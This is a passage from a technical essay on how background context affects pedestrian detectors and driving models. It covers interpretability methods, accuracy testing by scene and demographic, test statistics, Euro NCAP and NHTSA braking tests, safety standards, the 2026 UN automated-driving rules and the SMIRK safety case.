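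The score underestimates context dependence in two ways. For detectors, Dreyer and colleagues use a box to separate the object from its context, so relevance on the pavement between a pedestrian's legs counts as part of her. The score also leaves out negative relevance. If the motorway around the pedestrian in the example contributed −25 units, her context score would still be 0.4, although that contribution could make the detector miss her.

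L-CRP also can't explain why a detector missed an object if there is no box to trace, as when objects lost their detection candidates in Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests.

### Checking L-CRP by changing the background

To test the context score, Dreyer and colleagues covered the backgrounds of 60 detections with grey, random colours or noise, either opaque or half transparent. They measured how much each concept's relevance changed and compared this background sensitivity with the context score. The table includes Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes.

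| Network | Training images | Correlation using L-CRP | Correlation using activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Cityscapes | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Pascal VOC | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv6 | COCO | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| YOLOv5 | COCO | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The correlation was lowest for the only network trained on street scenes, a UNet. Based on the squared correlation, the context score accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in this network's background sensitivity, compared with 64% for YOLOv5. The low correlation may be due more to the UNet's poor performance than to street scenes. The researchers trained it on Cityscapes images reduced to 512 by 256 pixels, and its mean IoU was only 35.1%, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary network in Franchi and colleagues' test. A strong street detector could show a higher or lower correlation.

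L-CRP has a modest advantage over plain activation in these correlations. Its advantage is larger in the typical gap between the context score and the measured sensitivity, which was 0.17 for L-CRP and 0.40 for activation, because activation greatly overestimates the use of context. But the context score and the measured sensitivity both depend on relevance. The check therefore shows that the relevance of a concept with a high context score tends to change when the background changes, but not that the detector then misses the object.

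More direct evidence comes from a photograph of a dog and a frisbee. L-CRP showed that dog concepts contributed to YOLOv6's detection of the frisbee. When the researchers removed the dog and used software to fill the gap, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee. This confirms that the detection depended on the dog in this one image, as long as the fill did not alter the pixels around the frisbee.

They also switched off the dog concepts inside the network without changing the photographs. In images with a dog, the raw score for "frisbee", called a logit, fell by about 6%, while images without a dog showed no significant change. That drop is small. When the logit is converted to a confidence between 0 and 1, a 6% decrease would lower a confidence of 0.88 only to about 0.87. The effect may be small because YOLOv6 also represents the dog in channels that the researchers left on, or detecting the frisbee in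 the photograph where it was missed may have depended unusually heavily on the dog.

Switching off person concepts lowered surfboard scores much more than switching off surfboard concepts lowered person scores. In some images, switching off just three concepts made YOLOv6 miss a surfboard. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard.

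How often the evidence is available can explain this, but its strength cannot, since a surfboard in view almost guarantees that a person is there too. A network can use people to help find nearly every surfboard, but surfboards could help it find only one person in twenty, so it has to learn to recognise people without them. If the same holds on streets, the objects most at risk are those that nearly always appear with the same other object in training, like the skis in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

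### Probes that pick up the background

Whereas L-CRP has a person name the network's channels, a *probe* tests whether the network represents a concept chosen in advance. The researcher marks the concept in a set of images, runs them through the network and collects the list of numbers at each cell of one layer's feature map. A small linear classifier then learns a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high in cells that show the concept. If the classifier also locates the concept in new images, that layer contains information about it.

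A probe can itself learn a context bias. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven networks, including the detectors YOLOv5 and DETR. They then pasted the test objects onto different backgrounds and measured the IoU between the area the probe marked and the object's true outline. The table gives the change in IoU for Pascal VOC objects relative to a random mix of backgrounds, averaged over the seven networks.

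| Object | Road, one probe for all images | Road, average of single-image probes | Field, one probe for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −6.8% | −2.5% | +10.9% |
| Bus | −3.4% | −0.7% | +4.8% |
| Person | −2.3% | +1.9% | +1.1% |
| Bicycle | +0.3% | +4.3% | +10.9% |

Surprisingly, cars were harder to mark on a road than in a field. Some road photographs may have contained other cars, which would count as errors if the probe marked them. The researchers filtered the backgrounds to avoid this, but the filter could have missed a small, distant car. Fields may also be plainer, which would make any outline easier to find.

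Schwalbe and colleagues describe the drop on roads as consistent and alarming, but part of the apparent bias depends on how the researcher built the probe. The drop is fairly consistent for ordinary probes, which did worse on roads for 15 of the 20 Pascal VOC concepts. Averages of single-image probes did worse for only 11, and the two kinds of probe gave results with opposite signs for people.

Training a probe on random backgrounds helps to find the source of a bias. If the probe's performance no longer drops on a particular background, the drop came from the probe's own training images. If it still drops, the network may represent the concept differently on that background. Schwalbe and colleagues found that random backgrounds changed the probes considerably and made them more robust. Even a perfect probe would show only that a layer contains information about pedestrians, not that the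 detector uses it to draw a box.

### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a single unit can respond to several unrelated patterns. This often makes single units hard to name. For example, a unit that responds to both wheels and manhole covers can't accurately be called a wheel unit or a road unit.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network that converts a list of internal numbers *x* into a code *z* in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds the original list from it:

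x ≈ D × z

Each column of the table D is a pattern across many of the network's units, and each entry of *z* measures how strongly that pattern is present. If wheels and manhole covers both activate one unit but differ in which others they activate, the autoencoder can give each its own entry. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the resulting features as hypotheses that need to be tested in controlled experiments.

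Two studies from 2026 apply this to end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path. These models do not have to draw boxes around objects, so researchers may have no missed detections to count, but context can still affect what the car does.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) examined GTRS, a model that scores many possible paths and picks the best. It has separate outputs for criteria such as collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. They inserted an autoencoder just before these outputs and looked at the scenes that most activated each of its units. One group of units responded to scenes with a car ahead. They then replaced each unit's value with its average over the dataset and measured how much each output changed.

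In the replacement test, the "car ahead" units affected every output, including the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that GTRS has learned to associate a close car ahead with junctions and red lights, and so bases its traffic-light score partly on the car. The test does not confirm this explanation, because many scenes with a close car ahead also contain a traffic light, and the units may respond to both. Erasing the car from the image while leaving the light in place would separate the car's effect from the light's.

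In a second intervention, Motzkus and Bernhard set three units to zero because one seemed to worsen several outputs and the other two were closely correlated with it. The table shows scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
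| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the gain over the original model was 0.069. The units clearly affect driving, but the result doesn't show that they represented a false association. The changed model made less progress and chose more cautious paths, which alone could explain its better scores for collisions and staying on the road. Setting three other units to zero would show whether the choice of units mattered.

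Motzkus and Bernhard also studied iPad, a driving model that uses bird's-eye-view features, which describe the scene as if from above. Removing its rear camera changed none of the autoencoder's units. The model evidently ignored everything behind the car, so a model doesn't necessarily use every input available to it. However, their detailed analysis of concepts covers GTRS rather than iPad, and it doesn't show which parts of a bird's-eye view influence pedestrian recognition.

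Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained a planner with a single front camera on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public driving data. The planner also receives the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. When the researchers combined different images, movements and instructions, about two thirds of the variation in the autoencoder's units was unrelated to the image. A unit that seems to represent a junction could therefore mainly reflect that the self-driving car is moving slowly and has been instructed to turn.

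To isolate the effect of the image, the researchers edited it and kept the other inputs fixed. Their edits included turning 193 green lights red and adding 46 stop signs and 145 pedestrians. They then directly raised the value of each unit that responded most to an edit and checked whether the planned braking changed in the direction expected from the edit. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

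Some units did have a reliable effect. Raising the activity of one of them increased braking in all the scenes tested, which were the scenes where it was already most active. But for most units, one can infer little about their effect on braking from a strong response to a red light or a pedestrian. The tests also used recorded images, so the planner's choices never affected the next image.

The edits did not test context dependence either, because they added or altered objects instead of changing the surroundings of an unchanged object. The software also proposed only edits that suited the scene, such as adding pedestrians where a crosswalk was visible, so it avoided the unusual settings in which context bias would appear. An engineer could use the same tools to test for context dependence by keeping the pedestrian and removing the crosswalk. The engineer would need to check the edits, because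 in one image the software deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign.

### From a traced unit to a cause

Attribution estimates a unit's importance, and the estimate can be wrong. In a language model examined in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), switching off the unit ranked first for a task barely changed the probability of the answer, while switching off the unit ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. A ranked list of context concepts in a detector therefore needs to be checked by switching off the corresponding units before anyone relies on it.

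The location of a unit's activity can also be misleading. In a vision transformer, attention can make a unit active on a pedestrian because of something elsewhere in the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced units in CLIP, a general-purpose vision network, back to the image patches that caused their activity. One unit that appeared to detect open mouths was active on them only when eyes and a nose were also present. They confirmed such causes by inserting patches into images and measuring the response. A unit active on a pedestrian's legs could depend on the kerb in the same way.

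Some context has no specific location in the image. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that a unit may represent weather, lighting or the overall composition of a scene, none of which a heatmap can show well. In GTRS, the network's structure also produced strong relevance in the middle of the image, which could hide the actual source. A context score based on such a map would be unreliable even if it were calculated correctly.

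Naming a unit also requires interpretation. People usually choose the name by looking at the images in which the unit is most active or most relevant. If all of those show people on pavements, "pedestrian" and "pavement" fit equally well. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found three features in language models with similar labels about coffee. One responded to the word in any context, while another was so sensitive to context that its label did not explain its behaviour. Likewise, a reader could not tell from the label "pedestrian" whether a unit still responds to somebody on a motorway. As a partial remedy, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) proposes changing a feature, converting the network's altered numbers back into a picture and looking at what has changed.

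Interventions inside the network can also mislead, because setting a unit to zero while leaving the others unchanged can produce a combination of values that no real image would cause. This may have happened when Son and colleagues zeroed the road features. Using the average value, as Motzkus and Bernhard did, is not always better. If a unit is at 0 in half of all scenes and at 10 in the other half, its average of 5 never occurs. The network's reaction may then reflect the unrealistic values more than the loss of the concept.

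A milder intervention would copy the unit's value from a matched image, such as one edited to show the same pedestrian on grass instead of pavement. The network does produce this value for her, although it might not fit the values of the other units. An engineer could also run the detector on the edited image itself. If the detector misses her in both tests, the cause is less likely to be a disturbed network or a badly edited image, because each test avoids the other's main flaw.

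## Testing accuracy scene by scene

Engineers must find a miss before they can trace it through the network, and an overall score is little help in finding one. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues checked which pedestrians detectors miss by running eight published detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. They labelled the pedestrians in the "reasonable" subset by age and gender.

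The detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults on average. The paper lists the rate for children as "20.14% higher", but the difference is 20.14 percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often.

| Missed | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
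| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |

The gap between children and adults is 22.5 percentage points by day and 25.5 at night, but only 20.1 overall. The published rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared in night images, which are harder, and this difference narrows the overall gap. If children had appeared at night as often as adults, the overall gap would have been about 23 points.

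The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night their miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for women. The night difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. The overall gap was 1.2 points, which would look negligible without separate figures for day and night. Darkness may not be the direct cause, because the night images show different people, who may have worn different clothes or stood farther away.

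Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because of their size, since both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. They did not test this by comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels. If size explains the gap, a sharper camera would help; otherwise, the detectors may need more children in their training images.

The gap between the miss rates for adults and children is also a poor measure of how safe a detector is. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, while CSP, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children. CSP had the narrower gap but missed almost twice as many children.

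The average gap in miss rates between children and adults was about the same in rain (21.6 percentage points) as in dry weather (21.3). In rain, however, the gap was no longer statistically significant for three detectors, which the paper describes as a possible reduction in bias. The rainy images apparently include only 20 children, since every miss rate for them is a multiple of 5%, and with so few children even a large gap can fail a significance test. A report of accuracy by condition therefore needs to give the number of people and a margin of error beside each rate, as well as the score threshold and the number of false alarms at that threshold.

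### Properties that predict a miss

A tester also has to decide which conditions to report separately. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, examined 21 candidate factors as part of KI Absicherung, a German research project on the safety of AI in driving. They define a *performance-limiting factor* as a property that is associated with lower accuracy regardless of how common it is in the training data. Otherwise, a property could qualify just because the detector had seen few examples of it.

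The researchers trained six detectors on computer-generated street images and then trained five of them further on CityPersons. They plotted recall against each of 21 candidate properties of the pedestrians within 50 metres of the camera, and kept nine of those properties.

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Occlusion ratio | Share of the pedestrian that is hidden |
| Distance | Metres from the camera |
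| Box height | Height in pixels |
| Edge strength | Average change in brightness between neighbouring pixels |
| Boundary edge strength | The same, in a narrow band along the pedestrian's outline |
| Background edge strength | The same, without the pedestrian's own pixels |
| Crowdedness | Overlap with other pedestrians' boxes |
| Fog | Intensity set in the simulator |
| Wetness | Dry, moist or wet road, set in the simulator |

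Occlusion had the strongest effect. Boundary edge strength is more relevant to context because it depends on both the pedestrian and the background. For example, if a woman's coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a wall of brightness 200 behind her gives an edge 16 times as strong as a wall of brightness 50. The background can therefore affect detection even on an ordinary street.

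Crowdedness adds up a pedestrian's overlap with every neighbour, and gives less weight to neighbours of a very different size:

crowdedness = Σ (smaller box area ÷ larger box area) × (shared area ÷ pedestrian's box area)

For the two people 10 pixels apart in the earlier example, this gives 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. A neighbour whose box lies entirely inside the pedestrian's box and has a quarter of its area adds only 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06.

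The evidence for boundary edge strength is weaker than for occlusion. Its correlation with recall was low, but Bayzidi and colleagues kept it after inspecting the graph. This can be reasonable, because a correlation coefficient can understate the effect if recall rises steeply while the outline is very faint and then levels off. But people judging a graph by eye may disagree about what it shows.

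Smajić (2022), a co-author of the peer-reviewed paper, kept 16 of the same 21 candidates in a master's thesis, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*. The 16 include all nine from the paper. The thesis ranks occlusion, boundary edge strength, the box's proportions and its entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are) as the four most severe factors. The paper's list excludes the last two. The thesis also used its own accuracy measure, which accepts boxes with an IoU of only 0.25, so the difference may not be purely a matter of judgement, and the paper's shorter list is safer to rely on.

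The nine factors overlap. Distant people also appear small in the image, and people in crowds often hide one another. Because the researchers plotted one factor at a time, their results don't show how much of the effect of crowding comes from occlusion.

None of the 21 candidates describes the kind of place the pedestrian is in or the objects nearby. A woman in a pale coat, standing close to the camera on a dry road with nothing in front of her, would count as easy to detect even if that road were a motorway. In *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, Hagn and Grau (2022) trained a classifier to judge from factors such as occlusion and contrast whether a pedestrian should be detectable, then looked for people who should have been detectable but were missed. On CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, this revealed biases related to pose, ethnicity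 and location. A tester could check whether such misses also cluster around particular backgrounds. If they do, those backgrounds would be good choices for a controlled test of context bias.

### Sorting misses on CityPersons

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* replaces the reasonable subset with five groups. A pedestrian counts as clearly visible if her own pixels fill at least 60% of her box. Clearly visible pedestrians go in the near group if they are at least 190 pixels tall and in the distant group otherwise. The remaining pedestrians are sorted into three groups by whether other people, objects or both are hiding them, based on the pixel labels in the rest of the box.

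The CityPersons validation images contain 348 near people and 1,269 distant people who are clearly visible, along with 364 people hidden by objects, 438 hidden by other people and 130 hidden by both. Distant people make up 78% of the clearly visible group, so a single score for that group mostly reflects how well a system detects them.

The *filtered* miss rate covers one group at a time:

filtered miss rate = missed people in the group ÷ all people in the group

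The software averages it over the same nine false-alarm rates as LAMR. A second version counts only "ghost detections" as false alarms. These are boxes with no pedestrian near them, and they disrupt driving more than a second box on a real person does.

The researchers trained four detector designs 11 times each. The table gives average results, and lower is better.

| Design | Reasonable subset | Distant people | Near people | Near people, ghosts only |
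|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

The four models rank in the same order for distant people as on the reasonable subset, but in a different order for near people. FPN-ResNet-50 is worst by the usual score but second best for near people. MDLA-UP-34 is second best by the usual score but worst for near people when only ghosts count as false alarms.

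These averages don't show how the detectors perform at the threshold a car would use. The researchers therefore looked for the highest threshold at which each trained detector missed the fewest near people. This threshold was 0.08 for the BGC-HRNet-w32 detector with the best overall score and 0.24 for one of the FPN-ResNet-50 detectors. Seven of the 44 detectors missed one near person even at a threshold of 0.01, while the others could find all 348.

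The 190-pixel limit is about the height of a pedestrian 22 metres away, which is the braking distance described earlier for a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres. A pedestrian that far away would be only about 90 pixels tall, so many of the "distant" people would be within braking distance.

The groups are also only a rough guide to the causes of misses. Pixel labels contain no depth, so a car behind a thin pedestrian can count as an object in front of her. None of the groups covers unusual surroundings, so a miss caused by context bias would end up in whichever group matches the person's size and visibility.

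### Four hundred combinations

Reporting accuracy for each condition separately can miss effects that appear only in combination, such as the gender gap at night. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five levels of occlusion, four lighting conditions, four kinds of neighbour and five backgrounds give 400 combinations (5 × 4 × 4 × 5).

Suppose a tester wants to show that a detector misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians in each cell. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

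(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system misses nothing in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.1%. Testing all 400 cells this way takes 1.2 million trials. Finding all 348 near people in CityPersons gives a weaker upper bound of 0.9%, and this bound is too low because the researchers chose each threshold on the same images.

A detector can also fail this test by chance. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss raises the upper bound on its miss rate to 0.16%, which is above the permitted rate. To have 95% confidence in the whole grid, rather than in each cell separately, a tester would need about 9,000 trials per cell, or 3.6 million in total.

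Finding a serious weakness takes far less data. With about 60 people per cell, or 24,000 for the whole grid, a test has an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 30%. The results for children show that differences this large still exist, so a grid is useful long before anyone can demonstrate a miss rate of 0.1%.

Testing fewer cells also reduces the number of trials. A well-chosen set of 25 cells can include every pair of conditions, such as heavy occlusion and darkness, at least once. With 3,000 trials in each cell, the total would be 75,000. However, these tests could miss a failure that occurs only when three or four conditions coincide.

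### Why extra video frames add little

A camera that records 20 frames a second takes 100 pictures of a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds. Thirty such pedestrians would give 3,000 frames, but these are not independent trials, because the person and the background hardly change from one frame to the next.

If each person appears in *m* frames and the results for two frames of the same person have a correlation of ρ, then

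equivalent number of independent trials = frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the 3,000 frames provide about as much information as 33 independent trials. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 9% rather than 0.1%. The Caltech dataset has 250,000 labelled frames but only about 2,300 different pedestrians, fewer than are needed to test a single cell.

Tests on different people are also not always independent. If 3,000 people cross at the same place, the detector is tested against one background 3,000 times. In Son and colleagues' tests with pasted road users, accuracy varied widely from one background photograph to another, which suggests that results from a single place could be misleading. It is better to count each encounter between the car and a pedestrian as one trial, and to spread the encounters over many places. The detector passes a trial if it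 finds the person early enough for the car to stop.

### Filling the rare cells

Ordinary driving provides thousands of examples of visible pedestrians on pavements but hardly any of half-hidden ones on a motorway at night. Testers have four main ways to get more examples of these rare cases.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The same pedestrian can appear in every cell, with exact labels | Light and surfaces may not look real |
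| Edited photographs | A real pedestrian's pixels stay the same | Cut edges and missing shadows |
| Staged tests | Real camera, real light and a whole car | Few runs, with dummies on a test track |
| Fleet recordings | Real people on real streets | Rare cells fill very slowly |

Simulation is the only one of the four that could cheaply fill all 400 cells, but its results carry over to real images better for some factors than for others. In the German project, recall correlated with occlusion similarly in synthetic and real images, but its correlations with overall edge strength and with the pedestrian's brightness and contrast with the background differed more. Simulation therefore looks more reliable for testing occlusion than for testing lighting and background. Li and colleagues avoided generated images because they can look unnatural.

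A simulator can still be useful for finding cells where recognition may fail. Hagn's doctoral dissertation describes a method that searches for perception faults by varying the settings of synthetic images. A tester can then check the worst cells with edited photographs, as in ContextShift, or with a real car.

Fleet recordings are the best way to learn how often each cell occurs, but they can hide the detector's errors. If engineers select recordings in which the detector reported a pedestrian, they will never see the people it missed. Annotators or another sensor must find those people independently of the detector.

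### Braking tests with parked cars, poles and bystanders

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that gives new cars safety ratings, stages collisions with dummies to test automatic emergency braking. In 2026 it added "robustness layers", which change one part of a standard test. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that some systems had behaved inconsistently after small changes to the test conditions. A car tuned to a narrow set of tests could score well on them but do worse in slightly different conditions.

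Some of these layers come close to the clean test for context dependence. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists 13 ways to add objects or people to a test in which an adult pedestrian dummy crosses the road. One puts a dark SUV 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the dummy's path, so that the dummy may appear against a dark background. Others add a bystander, a bin, parked bicycles or a row of bollards without changing the dummy's path. Poles and bins can briefly hide part of the dummy, so these variations don't always separate the effect of context from that of occlusion. Two further tests take place at night, with the headlights of a stopped oncoming car shining towards the camera.

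In the standard test with a hidden child, a child dummy steps out from behind two parked vehicles. One variation moves a vehicle so that the dummy walks through a 1.3-metre gap between them, much as the girl in Santa Monica came out between two cars. Another swaps the positions of the larger and smaller vehicles, and a third starts the dummy closer to the car's path.

The robustness layers carry little weight in the rating. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Palao and colleagues estimate that the robustness layers make up about 10% of those 60, or roughly 6 points, which also cover tests with cars, motorcycles and bicycles. A car could lose all of these points and still get a high score.

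In the United States, NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking also includes a test in which a child runs out from behind parked cars in daylight. Its other pedestrian tests use adults who cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, and some of these tests take place in darkness. The standard has no equivalent of Euro NCAP's list of added objects and bystanders.

Both programmes test whether the whole car brakes, which matters more to a pedestrian than whether a detector detects them. But when a car fails, the result doesn't show whether the detector missed the dummy or the planner reacted too late. The number of runs is also far too small to establish a low miss rate. Ten successful runs in one condition would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the failure rate.

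The tests also cover a narrow range of people and places. Euro NCAP's list of pedestrian variations leaves out wheelchair users, pushchairs, dense crowds and people lying in the road. An early draft of the robustness scheme included rain, fog and dark clothing, but the July 2026 list gives no instructions for staging them. The tests take place on proving grounds, so a car can pass all of them without encountering a pedestrian in front of a shop window, a hedge or a motorway barrier.

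## What a safety case for perception must show about context

To argue that a car is safe on public roads, its maker has to connect the results of track tests to the places where the car will drive. The maker does this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system should work. Because recognition depends on the surroundings, the argument is weaker wherever evidence from one kind of surroundings has to support a claim about another.

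### Four standards

| Document | Edition | What it covers | How a missed pedestrian could fall under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | A faulty memory chip corrupts the camera image |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards from limited performance without any fault | The detector works as designed but misses a woman on a motorway |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training images show nobody on a motorway, although the ODD includes motorways |
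| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for driverless vehicles | The argument never considers people on motorways |

Context bias belongs mainly under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a biased network is doing what its training led it to do. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's process as a loop. Developers identify hazards and look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that can cause them. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet them. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again.

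An unusual background can be a triggering condition. A developer who knows that a detector relies on crosswalk stripes can list "no crosswalk" as a condition and test it. Otherwise, the developer would find it only by luck during the search for unknown scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar thinking to the data, training and testing of AI components. A PAS, or publicly available specification, often precedes a full standard. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for a detector. None of the four prescribes a particular analysis of a network's internal representations, though a manufacturer may include one as evidence.

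### The law at the end of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted on identical rules under two treaties, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026). Under the 1958 treaty, which has 62 parties, a car made in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition.

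The 1958 version had not taken effect by the end of the year. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

The rules require a manufacturer to submit a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management, show that its simulations and road tests are credible, and report serious incidents after launch, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. But the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle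 rules.

Public descriptions of the rules mention no requirement for evidence about internal representations. This is unsurprising, since the regulation is technology neutral, according to a professor quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). An authority could still question a manufacturer about context, because it may demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests, according to a law firm's reading of the draft in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

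How much evidence a safety case needs remains an open question. Guidance on this was still a draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A European Commission paper from October, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes evidence for safety cases among the items that need more work.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027. Neither law requires evidence about internal representations for approval.

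In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA does not approve vehicle technology in advance, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA sought views on the UN draft, partly to inform possible US rules.

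### A worked argument: SMIRK

Few manufacturers publish a full safety case, so the best example is a research system. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians, in a driving simulator and published it with the safety case for its recognition component. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it does, and the detection passes a final check against simple physical rules, the car brakes at full power.

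The safety case must support the claim that the system detects pedestrians in time within its operational design domain (ODD). An argument for this claim starts with the hazard and uses it to set a required miss rate. It then covers, in order, the conditions, the tests, the remaining risk and monitoring on the road.

SMIRK's two main hazards are missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. Borg and colleagues rated a miss as more severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated unnecessary braking as barely controllable, because the driver can do nothing about it. Both ratings are reasonable for a driver's aid, but the maker of a driverless car could not reuse the rating for a miss, or a miss rate that depends on it, because there is no driver to brake.

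The next step is to decide how many misses are acceptable. SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted image by image. A companion requirement, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, comes from an example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning. A driverless car would need a figure derived from risk:

required miss rate = tolerated collisions per mile ÷ critical encounters per mile

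A critical encounter is one that ends in a collision unless the car reacts. Suppose a company tolerates one collision from a missed pedestrian every 10 million miles, and a critical encounter happens every 10,000 miles. The detector can then miss the pedestrian in at most one of every 1,000 critical encounters.

That is a rate per encounter, and context dependence can first break the argument when the safety case converts it to a rate per image. If a detector misses 7% of images at random, the chance of missing the same pedestrian five times in a row is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000. But misses caused by the background tend to persist from one image to the next. In the worst case, a detector with a 7% miss rate misses 7% of pedestrians for the whole encounter.

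SMIRK partly deals with this by requiring that the detector miss a pedestrian no more than once in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images. This limits repeated misses, but the requirement could still be met if all the failed sequences involved the same kind of person or place.

A safety case also needs to define "in time" with a number. A car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h needs about 46 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 98 metres on a wet road, according to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, with a one-second reaction time. The 50-metre limit is therefore adequate only in dry conditions.

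### An ODD with almost no context

SMIRK's operational design domain is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who is always upright. Borg and colleagues chose such a simple domain so that they could complete the safety case.

Such a narrow operating domain also removes most of the context problem before testing begins. No parked vans hide pedestrians, no neighbouring object's bounding box can make the detector discard a pedestrian's, and the background is nearly always the same. This is a legitimate way to make a safety case manageable, provided the car stays inside the domain. A robotaxi company can narrow its domain in a similar way by avoiding certain roads, but it can't exclude parked cars or unusual pedestrians from a city.

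The researchers generated the data by putting eight computer-generated figures through the same 616 scenarios. They trained the detector on three figures and kept three others (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final test, which a separate team ran. These are good precautions against a detector that only memorises the people it was trained on.

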